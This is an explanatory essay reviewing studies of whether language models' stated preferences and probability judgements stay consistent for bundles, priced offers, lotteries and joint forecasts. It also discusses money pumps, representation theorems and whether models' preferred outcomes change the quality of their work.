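A model should not always value a combination of goods by adding up the value of each one. For example, a student may want two courses because they complement each other, or want only one of two that cover the same material. Some business schools assign course places with software in which students enter a value for each course and how pairs of courses interact, and students make mistakes when they enter this information.

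Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, tested whether a language model could help a student by comparing sets of five courses for her, based on preferences she describes in ordinary language. To reduce mistakes, the prompt tells the model to list the relevant preferences, complements and substitutes before it chooses.

The students were simulated people with known numerical preferences, which another language model turned into written descriptions. The language model standing in for each student agreed with the student's true preference in over 71% of comparisons. After a course-assignment system learned from these answers, students received bundles they valued 19.3% more than the ones their original error-prone reports would have got them. Using 20 answers from the students themselves instead raised the value by 14.2%.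 Every course had unlimited places, so students were not competing for them.

This is evidence that models can give useful answers about bundles whose parts interact, but a model can be fairly accurate and still be inconsistent. If a model standing in for a student is right 71% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its pairwise choices among three bundles will form a cycle 21% of the time, not much better than the 25% for random choices. The real figure may be lower, since a model probably makes most of its mistakes on bundles that the student likes almost equally.

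### An item and its price

An offer to sell something is also a compound option, since the buyer gets the item and loses the money. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, assume that the two parts add up. If item x is worth U(x) dollars to someone and costs p, the offer is worth:

U(x) − p

The assumption concerns only the item and the money. An item can have any value, so its own features may interact freely.

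Ford and colleagues gave language models a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. They also presented two offers and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

Suppose a traveller values flight A at $350 and flight B at $500, and they cost $300 and $400. A is worth $50 more than its price and B is worth $100 more, so B's price could rise by $50 before the traveller became indifferent. A model's direct answer should therefore be $50, and there are two ways to check it:

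- **Against separate valuations.** The model states the most that the traveller would pay for each flight. The calculation is then (500 − 400) − (350 − 300) = 50.
- **Against a path.** The model compares A with a third flight, and that flight with B. If the third flight is worth $420 and costs $350, the answers should be $20 and $30, which again add up to $50.

If the model's direct answer is $90, it is off by $40, or 11% of the average price of the two flights.

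Ford and colleagues asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They wrote three descriptions of a person for each domain, put each question in its own prompt, and asked it 15 times. They then estimated the item values that best fit all of a model's average answers. The table shows the typical remaining error, in dollars and as a share of the listed prices.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
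| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

Five of the models failed a test of exact consistency for all nine descriptions, and Qwen failed it for four.

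The errors are much larger for hotels, but the designs differ. For each description, there were 38 questions about 19 flights, so the fit had one adjustable value for every two answers. For hotels, there were 23 questions about three rooms. With so few values to adjust, the fit was much less able to accommodate contradictory answers. Ford and colleagues warn against treating the domains as a controlled comparison.

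In the table, a mismatch means that the 95% confidence interval for the discrepancy excludes zero. A reversal means that the two methods favour different offers and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

| Model | Mismatches with a path | Mismatches with separate valuations | Reversals with separate valuations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 85% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53% | 77% | 8% |
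| GPT-5.5 | 39% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40% | 65% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 88% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6% | 42% | 2% |

About 5% of comparisons should mismatch by chance, so Qwen's 6% for paths is not evidence of inconsistency. But its low mismatch counts don't mean it is the most consistent model, because its errors for hotels were the largest of all. This suggests that its answers varied too much for 15 repetitions to establish many mismatches.

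Models agreed less with their own separate valuations than with their paths. This fits Hsee's finding that people value things differently when they see them alone than when they see them side by side. The question about two offers also includes two prices that could influence the answer, while the question about a single item includes none.

Some mismatches might be reasonable. A traveller with only $400 to spend might give $400 as the most she would pay for either flight, even if she much prefers one. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such limits and the possibility that a dollar matters more to someone who has already spent a lot. This second possibility should matter most for apartments, which cost the most, but the errors for apartments were mostly the smallest relative to price. Mismatches with a path are harder to excuse this way, because the steps must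 add up as long as the person has a definite dollar value for each complete offer.

When Ford and colleagues divided four gradual changes into 8 or 16 steps, every model's average error was higher than with two steps. Small errors in the same direction would have this effect, since an error of $5 at each of 16 steps adds up to $80.

These results concern a model's judgements about what a described person would pay, not what the model would choose. Ford and colleagues tested no people, so it is unknown whether human answers would be any more consistent. They also did not test independence separately. Independence implies that adding the same cost to both offers should leave the answer unchanged, so a tester could check it by raising both prices by $100 and asking again.

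### Outcomes and their chances

The independence axiom for lotteries requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leave the preference between them unchanged:

L ≽ M ↔ αL + (1 − α)N ≽ αM + (1 − α)N

Here αL + (1 − α)N means playing lottery L with probability α and lottery N otherwise.

This differs from independence for conjunctions because a person receives either the shared component or the one they chose, but not both. The shopper from the earlier section preferred a loaf of bread to a carton of milk, but wanted the milk when another loaf came with either option. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the shopper gets a loaf or the item they chose. Their choice matters only if they get the chosen item, and in that case they have no other loaf, so they have no reason to switch to milk and should still choose the loaf.

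People nevertheless break the axiom. Many prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Mixing each option in the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing gives the second pair.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested the independence axiom together with the other three axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. It scored each one differently:

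- **Completeness.** The model must pick the same option when the two options swap places.
- **Transitivity.** Its choices among three options must not form a cycle.
- **Continuity.** It chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery over $30 and $10, and must switch only once as the chance of $30 rises from 0% to 100%.
- **Independence.** Its preference must survive mixing both options with the same lottery.

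Models across families and sizes satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. The paper concludes that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

The independence test is less informative than it seems, because its prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In the paper's example, one option is a 67% chance of $30 and the other is a 67% chance of $20, and both pay $10 otherwise. Anyone who wants more money should pick the $30 option, whether or not they follow expected utility. A model that picks the $20 option has misread the question or ignored the instruction, and reasoning may help mainly by preventing such mistakes. A better test would use choices like the one between $3,000 and a chance of $4,000, with no instruction about the goal.

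A model's choice can also differ from the conclusion of its printed reasoning. When Qwen3 8B was offered $20 or $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent". It then answered with the letter for $30.

#### Choices read from probabilities

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models without reasoning. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and ended with "I choose Option". For the seven open-weight models, the researchers read the logits, the scores a model gives to "A" and "B" as the next piece of text, instead of sampling answers. At a temperature of 1, the logits work as ratings in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the difference between them determines the probability that the model picks A over B. For closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities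 from repeated answers.

Position bias is easier to remove using the model's scores for "A" and "B" than using sampled answers. Suppose "A" scores 5 points higher than "B" when portfolio x is listed first, and 3 points higher when portfolio y is. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, which is the model's preference for x, and the remaining 4 points of the first gap are its bias toward "A". Averaging sampled answers over both orders would understate the preference.

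After this correction, all twelve models favoured the portfolio with a higher return and lower risk in every test. Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices were transitive in 86% of cases, and every other model's were in at least 95%. But when both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models chose one letter over 95% of the time.

This helps explain why models without reasoning do well here and badly in *Sparks of Rationality*, even though both studies included Qwen3 8B. A model with a strong position bias fails the completeness test in *Sparks of Rationality* whenever swapping the options changes its answer. The portfolio study first removes the bias, then examines the preference that remains.

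The study's "independence" score concerns irrelevant alternatives, not lotteries. It measures how much the odds of choosing one portfolio over another change when the researchers add a third that is worse than both. The scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds.

The study does contain some indirect evidence about lottery independence. The researchers fitted the choices with the formula:

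V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures how much the model dislikes risk. Under this formula, the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their values, so any model that follows it satisfies lottery independence. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores. But the researchers never mixed the portfolios, and a formula that slightly violates independence might fit just as well.

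### Comparing goods, prices and chances

| What the option combines | What models satisfy | What they break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amounts of several goods | GPT-3.5 nearly always satisfies GARP with two goods in the main version | GPT-3.5 breaks GARP more when prices or options take another form, and most models do not pass the test with moral questions |
| An item and a price | The preferred offer seldom clearly reverses | The dollar answers of all six models contradict one another |
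| Outcomes and chances | Models prefer higher returns with lower risk, and rarely form cycles | Models without reasoning often break the axioms of expected utility, and bad extra options shift the odds |

In the newer studies, models are more consistent about which option they prefer than about how strongly they prefer it. Claude Opus 4.8's comparisons of offers disagreed with its separate valuations 85% of the time, but clearly favoured a different offer only 13% of the time. In the portfolio study, rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a useless third option changed the strength of the preference. Models' answers are therefore more reliable for choosing the better of two options than for estimating dollar values that will be added together.

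An efficiency index of 0.997 can't be compared with an error of 4.6% of the price of a flight, because the index uses the smallest correction that removes every contradiction, while Ford and colleagues average the errors over all the questions. Counting failures also gives a different impression from the index. When GPT-3.5 divided money between itself and someone else, its average index was 0.997, but 19 of its 100 sets of purchases broke GARP.

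The studies also differ in whose preferences they measure. GPT-3.5 played a human decision maker, the models in Ford and colleagues' study judged what a described person would pay, and the lottery prompts often told models to maximise money. Only the portfolio study and Seror's moral questions had the model choose without a described person or a stated goal.

To compare the three kinds of combination fairly, a researcher would have to give the same model the same items in every form. The model could choose between a museum ticket and a cinema ticket, then between the same tickets with a book added to both, with $10 added to both prices, and with a coin toss deciding whether it gets the ticket or the book. If adding the book reverses the model's choice, the reversal could be reasonable, because the book may go better with one ticket than the other. That reason doesn't apply to the coin toss,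 where the model never gets both the book and a ticket.

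## What follows when a model fails or passes such a test?

Violating composition can cost money. Suppose a hotel guest prefers coffee to tea and a scone to toast, but prefers tea and toast together to coffee and a scone together. She has coffee and a scone, and a waiter offers her three swaps at ten cents each. She swaps both items for tea and toast, then the tea for coffee, then the toast for a scone. She ends up with the breakfast she started with, having paid thirty cents.

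| Swap | What she has afterwards | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee and a scone for tea and toast | Tea and toast | 10 cents |
| Tea for coffee | Coffee and toast | 20 cents |
| Toast for a scone | Coffee and a scone | 30 cents |

Each swap follows one of her three preferences, and she ends up with her original breakfast and thirty cents less. This is a money pump like the stamp collector's, although her preferences between single items contain no cycle. The philosopher Rabinowicz calls arguments of this kind pragmatic. They are meant to show that someone who violates a rule of rationality can be led into choices that are certain to leave them worse off, even if the person exploiting them knows no more than they do.

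A violation of independence allows a shorter money pump. If the guest prefers coffee to tea, but prefers tea and a scone to coffee and a scone, she can start with coffee and a scone, pay to swap the whole breakfast for tea and a scone, and then pay again to change the tea back to coffee.

### How to avoid the pump

The guest can protect herself by considering everything she has. When the waiter offers her coffee for her tea, she also has toast, so she is really choosing between coffee and toast and tea and toast. To accept all three swaps on this basis, she would need these preferences:

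coffee, scone ≻ coffee, toast ≻ tea, toast ≻ coffee, scone

These swaps form a cycle, so if her preferences between whole breakfasts are transitive, she will refuse at least one of them. The person without shoes would pay to exchange a hat and scarf for a pair of shoes, but would then refuse to give up the left shoe for a hat. Someone who violates composition is therefore exploitable only if they also have cyclic preferences between whole bundles or decide each swap in isolation.

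Looking ahead can also help. If the guest knows that all three offers are coming, she can see that accepting them would return her to the same breakfast with less money, and refuse the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump but argues that other versions catch people who use it. The cycle above allows one. The waiter announces three offers in order, and says that he will stop as soon as she accepts one:

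1. She pays ten cents to keep her coffee and scone.
2. She exchanges them for coffee and toast, free of charge.
3. She exchanges them for tea and toast, free of charge.

She reasons backwards from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers tea and toast to what she has. So if she refused the second offer, she would end up with tea and toast. She prefers coffee and toast, so she would accept the second offer. If she refused the first offer, she would therefore end up with coffee and toast, and she would rather pay ten cents to keep the scone. She pays for a breakfast she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

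Gustafsson also rejects the reply that people can escape money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it. But even his foresight-proof pumps work only on people with exploitable preferences, and this pump can't exploit a guest whose preferences between whole breakfasts are transitive.

Violations of conjunctive expansibility are harder to defend in this way. Suppose a tenant with only a balcony prefers "a garage and no balcony" to "a balcony and no garage", and pays to switch. The landlord then asks whether she would like a balcony or a garage, making clear that she can have only one. She prefers the balcony and pays to switch back. Considering the whole flat doesn't remove the contradiction, because both questions already describe the same two flats, and she has to notice this to choose consistently.

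### Trading with a language model

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* warns that if a model's choices form a cycle, a trading partner could systematically extract wealth from the person the model represents. A model that receives each offer in a new session, with no list of what it holds, can only decide on each one in isolation.

It is less clear whether anyone has made models carry out such trades. According to Andrews, a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper reports that money pumps can exploit language models' intransitive preferences. But Andrews does not say whether the models actually traded, and a researcher can construct a money pump on paper from a model's answers. Nobody appears to have published results from running the three-swap pump for compound options.

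Such an experiment would need a control, since a model that accepts every offer would also lose thirty cents. The experimenter could run the swaps in reverse, starting with tea and toast. A model with the guest's preferences would refuse to pay for the reversed swaps, while a model that accepts every offer would lose money again.

The experimenter should also run the trades both in one session and across separate sessions. A model that violates composition only because it switches between rankings may complete the pump across sessions but refuse a swap when it keeps to one ranking.

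### What a pass guarantees

Money pumps are arguments for accepting an axiom, while representation theorems establish what follows once an agent satisfies it. The forum post *there are no coherence theorems* stresses this difference, pointing out that the theorem behind expected utility does not mention exploitation.

A representation theorem shows that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. The objective could be a utility function, a set of beliefs or both. Andrews proposes using three such theorems to test and train language models.

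| Theorem | What the model does | What must exist if it passes | Penalty if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Finetti | Gives probabilities for related events | One probability distribution that fits every answer | The largest guaranteed profit from betting against the answers |
| Afriat | Buys bundles of goods at different prices | One utility function that explains every purchase | 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index |
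| Echenique and Saito | Divides money between payments in different possible states of the world | One set of beliefs and one utility function that together explain every division | How far the test must be relaxed before the choices pass |

The "if and only if" makes each test complete for the data collected. Once a set of purchases satisfies GARP, no further analysis of those purchases can show that they conflict with maximising a utility function, though new purchases could. A tester who checks only for contradictions between two purchases could miss a longer cycle.

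The tests don't need human judgements about which answers are right. A developer can generate choice problems, collect the model's answers, compute the penalty and use it in training. Andrews suggests giving the model the same role throughout each batch of questions, since a weather forecaster and an economist need not agree. He also suggests describing the same problem in several ways and penalising contradictions between the answers, and perhaps using a second model to find problems that the first is likely to fail.

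Andrews says that passing doesn't make a model's aims good. A model could have coherent beliefs and a coherent utility function that are both terrible. For example, a model that always preferred more people to fall ill could satisfy every axiom. He therefore presents the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

#### A theorem for conjunctions

None of Andrews's three theorems covers pairwise choices between options joined by "and". For additive preferences, however, the cancellation conditions can supply one. Each choice becomes a row of numbers, with +1 for every component of the chosen option and −1 for every component of the rejected one. The guest's choices give:

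| Choice | Coffee | Tea | Scone | Toast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee over tea | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A scone over toast | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Tea and toast over coffee and a scone | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in the five-item counterexample, the components cancel out, so no additive values explain her choices. Conversely, by a standard theorem about linear inequalities, if no selection of rows adds up to zero, even with repeats, then some additive values explain every choice. A computer can check this with linear programming, the method Andrews uses for de Finetti's theorem.

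This would be a poor penalty for general training because it would punish a model for valuing a pair of shoes more than the two shoes separately. A penalty based on independence, which Caradonna and Chambers show how to test on a finite set of choices, would have a similar problem. Either penalty would be suitable only for components that don't interact.

When each option excludes the other, conjunctive expansion only rewords the question. Andrews's procedure already penalises answers that change with the wording, so conjunctive expansibility needs no new theorem in this case.

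### Do highly ranked outcomes motivate a model?

A coherent ranking does not necessarily affect what a model does outside the test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this by offering outcomes to models as rewards for good work.

The researchers first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes, which were policies or lives saved, such as "60 giant pandas are saved from dying". The models' preferences were easy to measure, since ratings fitted to these choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back.

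Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for.

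The researchers compared 8,400 such pairs. They also ran three other comparisons to check that the prompts and judges could detect a difference in quality.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
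| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task after a correction for multiple tests, while the high-ranked outcome improved it in none. Neither a larger gap between the two outcomes' ratings nor letting the models reason before writing essays made a detectable difference. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

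This result is good evidence against a large effect, though the confidence interval doesn't rule out a small one. The models might have treated the sponsor as fictional, but they wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the consequences completely. That drop in quality could come from training to avoid helping with harm, which may not depend on how a model ranks outcomes. The researchers also did not test the newest and most capable models.

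*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Slama et al., 2026) reports that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model's ranking of options might therefore influence what it recommends or agrees to do without affecting the quality of its writing.

The rewards were single outcomes, so the experiment doesn't test any of the axioms for compound options. It also doesn't show that money pumps are harmless. A model that trades on someone's behalf affects that person through its choices, whether or not it would write a better essay to get the outcomes it prefers.

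### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Language models' beliefs can also be inconsistent, and researchers have tested beliefs about conjunctions directly. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks on forecasts of future events. Two of them compare the probability of A and B together with probabilities for the parts:

AND: max(P(A) + P(B) − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

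COND: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a government falls and a 70% chance that interest rates rise. By the first rule, the chance of both must be between 30% and 60%. If the model also gives a 50% chance that rates rise given that the government falls, the second rule makes the chance of both exactly 30%.

Paleka and colleagues measured violations by the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, now an old model, failed the AND check 24% of the time and the COND check 41% of the time. The AND check is easier to pass because it allows a range of answers.

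They then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its forecasts and what happened. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation on website questions | Correlation on questions from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
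| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The two conjunction checks predicted accuracy better than general knowledge did. But Paleka and colleagues tested only a few forecasters, and they acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues took forecasts from GPT-4o mini, asked it related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. This improved its results on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on the Brier score, a measure of accuracy. Forecasts can be consistent without being informative. If a forecaster always answers 50%, its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but they don't indicate which is more likely.

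#### Newer models and joint events

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied de Finetti's theorem to 15 more recent models. They asked the models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with a set of bets called a Dutch book.

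In one example, a model gave a probability of 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one happening. The first two add up to 78.33%. Someone who bets at these odds on each of the first two events and against the third, with each winning bet paying a third of a dollar, makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS 120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have learned the stock returns in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

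Asking about two stocks together made the answers less coherent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about both stocks' returns falling in particular ranges, the average profit rose by 0.24 cents per dollar. Adding questions can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets with the same number of questions. The profit was still about 0.1 cents higher when the joint probabilities had to sum to a single-stock probability.

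GPT-OSS 120B often gave incoherent probabilities when 14 questions about one stock were asked separately, but putting them all in the same prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence. Averaging repeated answers helped much less, because 95% of the model's answers were the same all five times. Putting single and compound choices in one prompt could likewise make a model's preferences more coherent.

### Why preferences have no Brier score

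Researchers can eventually check a forecast against the outcome. If a model gives a 90% chance of rain and it stays dry, the forecast scores badly, even if it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. No later event can show in the same way that a model should have preferred the library to the pool. The library may turn out to be popular, but that matters only if the model should care about a library's popularity.

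A choice that breaks composition may be reasonable if the components interact, whereas a forecast that breaks the AND rule must contain a mistake, because that rule holds for any events.

When a model chooses for someone whose preferences the researcher knows, such as a simulated student choosing courses, the researcher can check its choices against those preferences. A researcher could measure how often each model picks the bundle the student prefers and how often its choices contradict one another, then see whether the more consistent models are also more accurate. This check isn't available for a model's own preferences, such as between a library and a pool, because there are no independently known preferences to compare its choices with.
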